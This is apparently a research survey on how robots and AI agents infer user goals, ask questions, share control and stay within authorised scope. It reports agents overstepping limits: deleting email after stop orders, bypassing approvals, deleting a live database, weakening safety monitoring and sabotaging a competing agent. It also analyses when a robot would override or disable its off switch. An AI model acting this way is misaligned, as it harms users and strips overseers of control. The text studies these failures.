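Here H(C) is the uncertainty about which object the user wants, and H(C | a) is the uncertainty expected to remain after the user answers a question about attribute a. With four equally likely cups, H(C) is 2 bits. If all four cups have different colours, a question about colour removes both bits. If two are large and two are small, a question about size removes one bit. If all four are plastic, a question about material removes none.

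Several attributes are often equally informative, so the system breaks ties by choosing the one that people remember best. Terashima and colleagues tested this by showing pictures of objects to 1,200 people, who then closed the picture and ranked the attributes from memory. People ranked text first for books, drinks and snacks; colour first for cups and rubbish bins; and shape first for stuffed toys. Size came last for every kind of object.

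In an online test, the robot's software identified the right object from the person's answer 88.5% of the time, compared with 79.4% when a vision-language model wrote its own question freely and 73.7% when its question was limited to one attribute, which the model selected. People also found the software's questions easiest, with an average rank of 1.36 out of 3. A typical one was "Which book would you like: the red, orange or white one?" The model's own version for the same shelf was "Which color book would you like?", which leaves the person to work out the choices.

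The test favoured short questions because it included only scenes where one well-chosen attribute could identify the object. It also covered only the first question, assumed the software had detected every object correctly, and used pictures instead of a real robot. M R and colleagues found that longer questions worked better, but their users described a whole scene, while the users in this test picked one object from a few. A robot probably needs both short and long questions.

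### What these methods miss

Asking can help a great deal when the user knows the answer. *ONTOPLAN* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that combines language models with a symbolic map of a building and can ask about unclear instructions. One of its ten ambiguous tasks was to fetch the book the user had been reading yesterday. When a person answered its questions, the planner reached the goal in eight of the ten tasks. When an automatic reply just told it to make reasonable assumptions, it reached the goal in one, although eight of its plans could be carried out without an error. It also asked for clarification in nine of ten impossible tasks, such as fetching a skateboard that didn't exist. Nam and colleagues warn against drawing statistical conclusions from such small sets, and their planner had a complete and accurate map.

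**Users don't always know the answer.** KnowNo's guarantee assumes that they do, and the people in M R and colleagues' study could look at the target image whenever they wanted. A wrong answer can make a question not worth asking. Suppose the robot with the half-full glass asks the owner's husband, who is right about her drink four times out of five. If the robot does what he says, its expected cost from mistakes is

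(0.2 × 0.2 × 10) + (0.8 × 0.2 × 2) = 0.72

The question therefore saves 1.6 − 0.72 = 0.88 points, which is less than the 1-point penalty for asking it, so the robot should leave the glass alone.

A user also may not have an answer yet, as with the child's drawing under the fruit bowl, so the robot shouldn't treat her first reply as a settled intention. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests for this with users who miscommunicate and change their minds.

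**Questions add up.** Most of these methods treat each task separately, so a robot could ask one justified question about each of forty objects and still be unbearable. In M R and colleagues' study, people could answer 15 questions about each image but typically stopped after three, even though they were paid to take part. A robot could raise its threshold for asking after each question, save minor questions for a convenient moment, and remember the answers. Remembered answers can mislead it, though, since an answer about tonight's drink doesn't apply tomorrow.

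**The right option may be missing from the model's list.** KnowNo's fifth option, "an option not listed here", is meant for this case, but it works only if the model gives it enough confidence. If the model gives a wrong option 90% confidence, the robot will carry it out without asking. The guarantee still holds if such errors are no more common than in the calibration set, but it can't be used to identify individual errors.

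Value-of-information methods have the same weakness. If the robot with the half-full glass never considers that its owner might still want the drink, it will calculate that asking has no value. CLEAT's controller can only choose to ask about things that other software has listed. This is probably why agents so rarely asked about missing constraints in the AM-Bench tests.

M R and colleagues' training is the most promising response, because it rewards a model for discovering details that nothing in the request points to. So far it has been used only for images, where a model can learn what people usually specify, such as colours and positions. It is much less clear whether a model would learn to ask about a drawing under a fruit bowl.

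## Inferring a goal from what the user does

A machine can treat a user's actions, such as reaching towards a shelf, pushing a joystick, or taking a plate back out of the dishwasher, as evidence about her goal. Unlike answering questions, this takes no extra time or effort from her. Her actions are weaker evidence than a clear answer, because she may be clumsy or may have a goal the machine doesn't account for.

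### From movements to goals

Suppose a robot's owner is about to pick up one of two mugs, and the robot starts with even odds on each. Her hand moves to the left. She would make this movement with probability 0.8 if she wanted the left mug and 0.3 if she wanted the right one, perhaps because she sometimes has to reach around the kettle. Bayes' rule gives

P(left mug | one movement) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 73%

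If she makes the same movement again, the robot repeats the calculation, starting from 73% instead of 50%:

P(left mug | two movements) = (0.73 × 0.8) / (0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.3) ≈ 88%

The 88% figure treats the second movement as independent evidence. If she moved left both times to get around the same kettle, the robot has counted one piece of evidence twice, and 88% is too high.

Robots rarely have measured figures like 0.8 and 0.3, so designers usually calculate them. They assume that people choose better actions more often, but not always:

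P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

Here β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. If she can move left or right, and moving left is 1.4 points better for reaching the left mug, a β of 1 gives the 80% above. A β of 0 would make her movements random, and a β of 5 would have her move left about 99.9% of the time.

This assumption comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with behaviour and looks for the reward function that best explains it. (Inverse reward design applies similar reasoning to a reward that a designer wrote.)

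Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, use this approach to work out which object a person is steering a robot arm towards. They point out that once the robot starts helping, it causes part of the arm's movement. If it treated that movement as evidence of the person's goal, it would become more confident in whichever goal it already rated most likely, so their method uses only the person's joystick input.

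A robot can also combine several kinds of evidence. In *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026) multiply the probabilities for joystick movements by those for where the person is looking. If the owner is three times as likely to look at the left mug when she wants it as when she doesn't, one look and one movement together raise the robot's estimate that she wants it from 50% to 89%.

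### Sharing control of an arm or a wheelchair

People with limited use of their hands can mount a robot arm on a power wheelchair and steer it with the wheelchair's joystick. The joystick has two axes, but placing and turning the robot's hand requires six, so the user must keep switching between modes. *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users* cites research in which switching took 17.4% of the task time. It also cites an expert user who said that picking up a piece of fruit and bringing it to the mouth could take up to 45 minutes.

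Shared autonomy could save much of this work. The most common form is blending:

movement = (1 − α) × user's input + α × robot's suggestion

The robot picks the most likely goal and works out how to reach it, and α rises from 0 towards 1 as the robot's confidence grows. In the version that Javdani and colleagues tested, confidence depends on the hand's distance from the nearest object, and the robot gives no help until the hand is fairly close.

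Another weakness of blending is that nobody checks the combined movement. If the user steers around the left of a jug and the robot steers around the right, the average of the two paths may go straight into the jug.

Javdani and colleagues propose planning with the uncertainty instead. The robot considers every possible goal, weights each by its probability, and chooses the action with the best expected result. Suppose that moving forward brings the hand closer to both mugs, while veering left helps with only one of them:

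| Action | Value if she wants the left mug | Value if she wants the right mug | Expected at 50% | Expected at 73% | Expected at 88% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Move forward** | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Veer left** | 13 | −5 | 4 | 8.1 | 10.8 |

The robot starts by moving forward, which is useful whichever mug she wants, and veers left only after her second movement. Working out the best plan exactly would take too long, so Javdani and colleagues have the robot calculate as though it will learn the true goal a moment later. As a result, it never moves just to find out what the goal is. This shortcut is reasonable when the user is steering all the time, because her steering keeps providing evidence anyway.

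The researchers first compared the two methods with 10 people who had experience with robots. Planning let participants grasp objects faster and with less joystick input, but they felt less in control. They tended to prefer blending, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. One participant said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own".

Preferences changed when the task was harder. In the second study, 23 able-bodied people tried to spear one of three bites of food with a fork on a robot arm. They used direct control, blending, planning, and full autonomy, in which the robot chose the bite. They felt less in control at each step from direct control to full autonomy. They still liked planning more than blending, and planning was faster and more successful than blending or direct control. Full autonomy was the fastest, but one person complained that the robot ignored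 the marshmallow they wanted.

Blending was no faster than no help. It took 29.4 seconds on average to become confident enough to assist, and by then people had usually done the hardest part, turning the fork to point downwards. These results suggest that people will give up some control over a difficult movement as long as they still choose its purpose.

Genua and colleagues make the change of control gradual. Their robot arm chooses its path by minimising, in simplified form,

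H × (distance from where the user is steering) + (1 − H) × (average distance from the possible goals, weighted by probability)

H measures the robot's uncertainty, from 0 when it is sure of one goal to 1 when all are equally likely. With two mugs, H is 1 at the start, 0.85 after the owner's first movement and 0.54 after her second. The robot therefore takes over gradually, and it gives control back if she starts heading elsewhere.

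In their study, 20 people picked items out of a crowded box. Each item took 4.4 seconds on average with this method, compared with 11.2 and 24.7 seconds for two methods based on distance. People rated their sense of control with this method at 5.65 out of 7, about the same as the 5.80 they gave the 11.2-second method, even though the latter left most of the steering to them. The slowest method scored 3.10 and often pulled the arm towards the wrong item, so people seem to be bothered more by bad help than by being helped at all.

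That is hard to reconcile with the earlier studies, in which more help always reduced the sense of control. The newer method may have inferred goals more accurately, or 20 people may be too few to reveal a small difference. Genua and colleagues also haven't tested their method without gaze data, so it isn't clear how much that data contributed.

*CoNav Chair* (2025) had 21 people navigate a cramped indoor space in a wheelchair, and found shared control more usable overall than manual or fully autonomous driving. No participant in this study or the feeding study had an impairment. An experienced wheelchair user may steer much better than these volunteers and want much less help, or may tire sooner and want more.

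*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) observes that people often waste effort steering after the robot has inferred their goal, because they can't tell that it has. In a study of 25 people, *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) found that pictures or sounds indicating the robot's guess reduced the need for corrections.

### Assistance games

Javdani and colleagues assume that the user acts as if the robot weren't helping. People don't always do this. In their grasping study, some participants let the robot do most of the work and nudged it only when it was heading for the wrong object. An assistance game allows for this, because it treats the person and the machine as two players on the same side. It consists of:

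- a set of states s that the world can be in
- the actions a_H available to the person and a_R available to the machine
- a set of possible goals θ, and a probability for each one at the start
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which both players share
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

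The person knows θ and can use it when choosing an action. The machine sees only the history of states and actions. A solution is a pair of policies, π_H for the person and π_R for the machine, that makes this as large as possible:

J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ γ^(t−1) × R(s_t, a_H,t, a_R,t; θ) ]

E is the average over the possible goals and outcomes, and the sum runs over the time steps t. The reward depends on the true goal and not on whether the person approves, so looking helpful doesn't by itself increase it. The machine also has an incentive to learn about θ, since a better guess leads to more reward. But a designer has to supply the list of possible goals and their starting probabilities, and the machine can't discover a goal that isn't on the list by playing the game.

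### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had solved only assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant for a game with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person builds a house in the game Minecraft, and the assistant helps without knowing what the house should look like. Each block that either of them correctly places or removes earns 1 point, and each mistake loses 1.

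The first attempt used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. The assistant had to use a single noisy score to learn, at the same time, how to guess which house the user wanted and how to act on its guesses. Most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing.

AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by simulating possible moves ahead. AlphaZero could do this because it knew the rules and the score. In the Minecraft game, the score depends on a house the assistant can't see, so it has to predict that too:

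1. A neural network reads the history of what both players have done.
2. For each position in the grid, it predicts which type of block belongs there. It also predicts what the person will do next.
3. A search program uses these predictions to simulate sequences of moves, averaging the reward over the houses that seem likely.
4. The assistant picks a move that does well in the simulations.
5. Training compares the predictions with the real house and the person's real actions, and adjusts the network.

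Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistant with a simulated person on houses it had never seen:

| | Actions by the simulated person | House completed | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No assistant** | 200 | 70.8% | – |
| **Best version of PPO** | 191 | 74.1% | 7.2% |
| **AssistanceZero** | 158 | 79.8% | 27.0% |

Turning off the search after training did not change these results, so the search seems to matter mainly for training the network.

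Next, 16 people each built a house in four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert, and they needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were particularly impressed by how it handled corrections. In one case it had built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it worked out the right height and removed the others.

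This is good evidence that assistance games can work with a huge number of goals. It is weaker evidence about homes. The participants had a blueprint of the house on their screens, so they always knew exactly what they wanted, whereas the owner of the cluttered table has no view yet on the child's drawing. Misplaced blocks are also easy to remove.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026) gave the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee on how well the assistant performs. In its version of an assistance game, a person and an assistant play many rounds, and the goal can change each round. The person sees the goal and acts, and the assistant sees only that action before choosing its own. Both then learn the reward.

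The number of possible strategies makes the problem hard. With ten goals and five actions for each player, there are already about 30 billion pairs of policies. The new methods avoid searching through them all, and over time they earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair would have earned. Their total shortfall from that 63% grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds. Ignoring constants, the average shortfall after 10,000 rounds is 0.1 points per round, or about 0.01 if the players agree on a code beforehand.

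Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a share above 63% in every game unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised programs could solve a large class of problems that most computer scientists think are too hard for them. This limit applies to the worst case, so an assistant may do much better in a particular game. A bigger problem in practice is that the guarantee requires the person to follow a learning algorithm too. It also doesn't cover goals that change in response to what the assistant does, as people's goals often do.

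### When a robot should let itself be switched off

*The Off-Switch Game* uses a very small assistance game to work out when a robot should let its user decide whether to stop it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or defer by announcing the action and giving the user a chance to switch the robot off first.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, and she knows which it is. The robot doesn't. Its options are worth

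- acting: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The robot does best by deferring to the user, because she allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad. This holds however likely the robot thinks the action is to be good, as long as the robot isn't already certain either way and the user never makes a mistake.

Now suppose she makes the wrong choice at a rate e, blocking a good action or allowing a bad one. Deferring is then worth

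0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.3 × e × (−20) = 7 − 13e

This beats acting only if 7 − 13e is more than 1, so e has to be below 6/13, or about 46%. If she pressed the switch at random, e would be 50% and the robot would do better to ignore her.

How reliable a person must be for the robot to defer depends on how confident the robot is. If the robot puts the chance of harm at 30%, the person only has to be right more than half the time. If it puts the chance at 1%, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, where e is the person's error rate, so the robot should defer only to someone who errs less than about 2% of the time. If it is certain that acting is harmless, it should overrule anyone who might ever be wrong.

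That is sometimes the right result. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer her an off switch. The paper also uses a more realistic model of mistakes, in which people err less when more is at stake. This favours deferring, because people are most likely to stop the worst actions.

Later work supports the link between uncertainty and deference. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) stresses that a robot can't always trust the person to be rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is only partly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences.

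Designers can't simply make robots as uncertain as possible, though. A robot that has no idea what its owner wants won't know which action to propose, and the loss grows with the number of actions it could choose from. The game also assumes that the robot can learn its owner's preferences only through the off switch. If it had another way to learn them, it might disable the switch, find out what she wants, and then decide for itself.

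### Where inference goes wrong

**Behaviour often fits several goals.** If the owner picks up the left mug, she may want to drink from it or wash it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a case where this kind of ambiguity leaves a person with no way to correct a robot. The person and the robot are building a small tower and have stacked two blocks. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs two more blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. She places a block, and then the robot places the last one.

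Suppose she wants the wide shape but the robot gives it a probability of only 20%. She puts a block at the side. The robot reasons that she would always do this for the wide shape and would do it half the time for the tall one:

P(wide | side) = (0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 33%

The tall shape still looks more likely, so the robot puts its block on top and finishes the wrong shape. It makes the same mistake whenever it starts with a probability below one third for the shape she wants, however rational it assumes she is. If she had put her block on top, the robot would have been certain that she wanted the tall shape.

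Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose that the robot assume the user is also trying to be understood. If she wanted the tall shape, putting a block on top would have made that obvious. She put hers at the side, so the robot infers in a single step that she wants the wide one. The signal takes no extra effort because she had to place that block anyway. They prove that this strategy is optimal in games where every goal has its own signal and signalling takes no extra effort.

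Many tasks aren't like that, and real people may not think about signalling. If someone wants the tall shape but happens to start at the side, the robot would now give them the wrong one with high confidence. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the robot at least becomes more responsive to what people do. They tested it only with simulated players, so we don't know whether real people would learn the code.

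A robot can also learn about a person's intentions by acting and watching how they respond. In *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Hsu and Lee, 2018), a self-driving car starts to change lanes to see how the driver in the next lane reacts. A cautious driver slows down and an aggressive one speeds up, which the car would not have learned by waiting. This worked well in a simulator, but people felt unsafe when the car did it at close range, so it also learned from an expert driver when not to try it. In a kitchen, asking is usually safer than testing someone's reactions.

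**The model of the person may be wrong.** Suppose the owner has a tremor, so she moves left with probability 0.6 when she wants the left mug and 0.5 when she wants the right one. Two movements to the left should make the robot only 59% confident that she wants the left mug. If it uses the original figures, it will be 88% confident.

Laidlaw and colleagues found that an assistant's model of people affects how well it helps. They trained assistants with eight such models. Two assumed that people choose nearly the best action every time, and these simulated people finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. Assistants trained with those two models did worst. The best models combined some planning with imitation of real players, and making them took only 18 recorded games by five people. For assistive robots, *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning,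 Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes systems that learn each user's reaction time and precision and adjust their help to match. This should suit someone with a tremor much better than a fixed model would.

Inferring a goal doesn't help when the user's goal isn't on the robot's list. The probabilities of the listed goals always add up to 100%, so if she is reaching for the sugar behind the left mug, the robot will give the mug a high probability and hand it to her. One remedy is to check how well the most likely goal explains what she is doing. *GUIDER* (2026) describes a system by Zurek and colleagues that hands control back to the user when none of the goals on its list fits her behaviour. This seems a sensible default for any robot that helps with movement, since a user who gets control back is no worse off than she was without help.

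**Robots can misread corrections.** The Intent Lab at Carnegie Mellon University describes a robot that carries coffee mugs. A person pushes its arm down because she wants it to keep the mugs close to the table. The push also tilts the arm slightly, so the robot learns to carry mugs at an angle and spills the coffee. A push changes the arm's height, angle and speed at once, and the robot has to work out which of them she cared about. AssistanceZero learned well from corrections partly because breaking a block changes only one thing.

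The Intent Lab proposes that robots learn only from feedback they can interpret. The robot with the mug could stop when she pushes it and go where she puts it, but not change how it carries other mugs until it has a good explanation for the push. Javdani and colleagues' feeding robot needed a similar safeguard. When its camera had located a bite incorrectly, the robot kept pulling the fork back to the wrong place while the user tried to correct it.

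**Confidence in a wrong goal makes all of this worse.** Suppose that handing the owner with the tremor the mug she wants is worth +10, and handing her the other one, which is full of hot tea, is worth −20. At the correct probability of 59% that she wants the left mug, handing it to her without checking would do more harm than good on average. The robot should defer to her if she errs less than about 42% of the time, and otherwise do nothing. At its mistaken 88%, it will hand over the mug without deferring once it thinks she errs more than about 20% of the time, and her tremor may well lead it to think so. It would then ignore her objection, which could have shown that it was wrong about the mug.

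The usual proposal is to calibrate a robot's confidence, so that when it is 88% sure, it is right 88% of the time. Cardona, Kumbhar and Artemiadis (2025), in *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction*, say that software that estimates a person's intent has to pass this kind of uncertainty on to the software that moves the robot. They found that researchers mostly still develop the two separately. Calibration holds only on average, so even a well-calibrated robot can be badly wrong about an unusual person. A household robot should therefore have a stop button that works regardless of what the robot has inferred about the person pressing it.

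## Staying within what the user authorised

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, asked an AI agent called OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. According to her account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she told it "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting her email anyway. Her screenshot shows her asking at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then telling it three times in three minutes to stop, while it kept going. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was running on.

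Yue had tried the agent on a small test inbox, where it worked well. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which software shortens the earlier part of a long conversation so that the model can keep working. The shortened version left out her instruction to wait. She called this a "rookie mistake" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). But the setup was weak even before the compaction, because the agent could already delete email and only a sentence in its conversation kept it from doing so.

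Deleting those messages would have been wrong even if every one of them was junk. Yue presumably wanted a tidier inbox, and the agent was giving her one, but she also intended to decide for herself what to delete.

### Permission and access

Access is what the software lets an agent do. Permission is what the user has granted, and the actions it covers for a task are the authorised scope. A home robot that can open the dishwasher can also open a desk drawer, but "clear the table" doesn't permit it to. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, counts a violation whenever an agent changes something that it has access to but that lies outside its assignment:

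overreach = (actions the software allows) − (actions the user authorised)

This gap is often wide, because people set up accounts for many tasks and then give an agent only one of those tasks. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes Kiro, an Amazon agent assigned to fix a bug. It inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the rule that two people must approve such changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. The paper also describes a Replit coding agent that deleted a founder's live database during a freeze on all changes. *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026) covers an agent that reportedly removed someone from a waiting list.

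Agents can also mistake access for permission. Kanchi cites Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure that Claude models had compromised three outside organisations during security tests, wrongly treating every system they could reach as in scope. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

The law of agency has long dealt with the same gap between people. It covers anyone who acts for someone else, such as an estate agent or an employee who signs contracts. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of American law, an agent has actual authority to take an action if she reasonably believes, from what the other person has conveyed, that he wants her to take it. She has a duty to stay within that authority, even if her keys or passwords would let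 her do more.

Authority can be implied. The Ninth Circuit's *Agent—Scope of Authority Defined*, a model instruction for American juries, includes duties assigned "expressly or impliedly". Open Casebook, a source of legal teaching materials, gives the example of asking someone to repair your brakes. You don't have to authorise each turn of the socket wrench, but you haven't authorised a research laboratory for new braking technology. Ordering parts is somewhere in between. An AI agent has to make the same kind of judgement, because it would be useless if it could do only what the user mentioned.

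Authority can also change during a task. DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, explains that an agent must interpret her instructions according to what she reasonably understands the person she acts for would want when she acts, rather than when he gave them. Under the Restatement, her authority ends once she has notice that he has withdrawn it or should realise that he would no longer agree. By that standard, Yue's first order to stop ended any authority the agent had.

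The Restatement defines an agent as a person who has agreed to act for someone, so its rules don't automatically apply to software. But they show why good results don't excuse overreach, and why overreach can be expensive. If a third party reasonably relies on an agent's apparent authority, the person the agent represents may have to honour a deal he never approved.

### How often agents overstep

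Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built a benchmark, AuthorizationBench, to measure how often agents leave their authorised scope. They collected 44 real cases of overreach and wrote an authorisation contract for each one:

A = (I, C, O)

- **I** is the user's instruction. For example, she asks the agent to find out why her code won't compile and to consult a forum.
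- **C** is the set of completion criteria. Here, the agent has to report the correct fix.
- **O** is the set of actions outside the authorisation. Here, it is posting on the forum from her account.

A run counts as complete if it meets at least one criterion in C, and as out of scope if the agent takes at least one action in O. The two judgements are independent. In one run of the forum task, the agent published sensitive code in a reply and then reported the correct fix, so the run was both complete and out of scope.

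Zhang and colleagues expanded the 44 cases to 286 tasks by varying the setting, the pressure on the agent and the harm that overstepping would do. The test environment never blocks the out-of-scope action, and the agent can always finish the task without it. A simulated user replies only when the agent asks something, and refuses any out-of-scope proposal. They ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three harnesses, for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs.

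Agents went out of scope in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both with high reasoning effort and the same harness. Among runs that completed the task, the rate was almost the same, at 19.1%. Some agents went out of scope and still didn't finish. For example, when a user asked for a sales target that was in the agent's workspace, Gemini 3.8 Flash searched outside the workspace, read a private finance file and ran out of steps.

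| Runs compared | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| **Low reasoning effort** | 19.3% |
| **High reasoning effort** | 19.1% |
| **Overstepping does direct harm** | 17.9% |
| **Overstepping does no direct harm** | 20.8% |
| **Malicious text tries to mislead the agent** | 17.6% |
| **Ordinary pressure only** | 23.5% |
| **Agent consulted the user before finishing** | 14.0% |
| **Agent didn't consult the user first** | 21.6% |

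More reasoning made almost no difference overall, which suggests that agents don't overstep simply because they haven't thought long enough. The difference between harmful and harmless overreach was small enough to be due to chance, so a safety test that measures only harm would miss much of the overreach. Agents did significantly worse under ordinary pressure than under attack, perhaps because developers train models to resist attacks.

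The last comparison shows an association between asking and staying in scope, but it doesn't establish that asking keeps agents in scope, because the agents chose whether to ask and were not randomly assigned to do so. An agent that asks may be more careful in other ways, or the limits may be more obvious in tasks that prompt a question. The association remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and domain, but those adjustments don't remove differences between individual tasks. Their simulated user also never approved overreach, whereas real people often do.

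Zhang and colleagues' figures are better for comparing conditions than for predicting how often agents will exceed their authorisation in everyday use. They go too far in writing that someone who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to do so in one of them. They built the tasks from cases where agents had already overstepped and added pressure to do it again, so everyday rates may be much lower. On the other hand, the benchmark detects only the actions listed in each contract, so it misses any other overreach in the same runs.

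### Listing an action invites agents to use it

Kanchi tested what leads an agent to use access without permission. Two copies of a model each had to get a software release through automated checks before a deadline, and they shared the computers that ran the checks. Each copy's written assignment covered its own release. The software let each copy cancel or restart the other's work, which would ruin the other's score.

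Kanchi varied three things: whether the agent's list of possible actions included those on the other release, whether the list stated what the agent would gain from them, and whether the agent's reward depended on beating the other one. The tool for interfering was available throughout. These are the numbers of runs, out of 52, in which an agent interfered:

| Reward | Action on the other release | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
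|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Either kind** | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Own result only** | Listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Own result only** | Listed with its payoff | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| **Competitive** | Listed | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| **Competitive** | Listed with its payoff | 18 | 52 | 48 |

Listing an action does invite agents to use it, but in this experiment they also needed a reason. Listing had no effect when there was neither competition nor a stated payoff. A list isn't always necessary, since an agent interfered without one in 1 of 60 runs of a smaller, earlier test in another setting. Still, a designer who shows an agent every action its account allows, with the benefits of each, is inviting it to take actions the user never authorised, and this is easy to avoid.

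Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, never interfered in 100 runs between them. This is encouraging, although each condition had only 10 or 20 runs per model and Opus 5.5 may have realised it was being tested. The models mostly explained their refusals by saying that interfering would be harmful or unfair, and much less often by saying that the other release wasn't theirs to touch. Concern about harm or unfairness would protect a competitor's release, but it wouldn't have protected Yue's junk mail.

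### What users notice

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, studied overreach from the user's side. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and used a language model to find complaints about how agents had handled a task. From these complaints they built MANDATE, a classification of 23 kinds of failure in seven groups. One group covers the limits of an agent's autonomy. It includes working beyond the task, taking serious steps without asking, bypassing security controls, and giving other agents too much power, as well as the opposite fault of asking when the user had told the agent to go ahead.

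That group makes up 15.7% of the 6,623 failures they found. We can't work out from this how often agents overstep, because people rarely post about tasks that went well. They are more likely to report something strange or infuriating, and many of these communities are about coding. The language model also missed about a third of the failures in a sample that people had checked.

The Reddit posts are useful for finding out what can go wrong, but the counts don't reliably show even which failures are more common. Mittal and colleagues showed written examples to 73 experienced users of AI agents and asked whether they had met each kind of failure. Their answers barely correlated with the Reddit counts. For example, 13 of 16 people had dealt with an agent that flattered them or apologised too much, but only 1.3% of the complaints were about this.

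The 73 users also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They generally thought the more severe failures were harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Bypassing a security control had the highest severity rating, 4.24 out of 5, while asking too often scored only 1.93. People apparently mind an unnecessary question much less than an unauthorised step, which is a reason to err towards asking when an action might be out of scope.

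The survey collected opinions about written scenarios, and only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less severe and easier to notice than people who thought it plausible but hadn't experienced it, so part of the correlation may come from unfamiliarity. The survey may also understate how common hidden failures are, because people can't report a failure they never noticed.

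Users who had this kind of failure often proposed changing the agent's permissions. For failures in general, the most common remedy was to change the agent's instructions, the kind of protection that Yue lost.

### Do rules written by users help?

In principle, a user could set her limits before the agent starts and have software enforce them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

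The first group approved or refused each action. In the second group, a language model let some actions through and passed the rest, including all seven cases of overreach, to the person. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Decided every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote rules |
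|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| **Requests for approval per person** | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| **Overreach approved when the agent asked** | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| **Overreach blocked** | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| **Time spent, including writing rules** | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After correction for multiple comparisons, only their difference from the first group was statistically reliable. Yan assigned some later recruits to the rules group without randomising, but excluding them gave a similar result.

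The rules had so little effect because most of them left the decision until the action came up. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran automatically. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked two overreach actions and nothing useful, 23 of the 35 people chose "ask".

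That choice was understandable, because the participants had to set broad rules without knowing what the agent would propose. An "allow" rule works like the advance consent that DeMott describes in agency law, which can bind someone to a later deal she no longer wants. But these reasons don't explain why the participants then approved so much more than the other groups, and the study can't settle that question. They may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the dangerous cases. They felt as much in control as the other groups did.

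If the agent asks before buying a lounge pass and the user says yes, she has authorised the purchase, even though the study counts it as overreach. The study therefore measures how well each design kept the agent to its original task, rather than how often the agent acted without permission. Some approvals still look careless. In 56 cases the rules sent the user an overreach action that she had said, before the simulation, she would never want, and she approved 24 of them.

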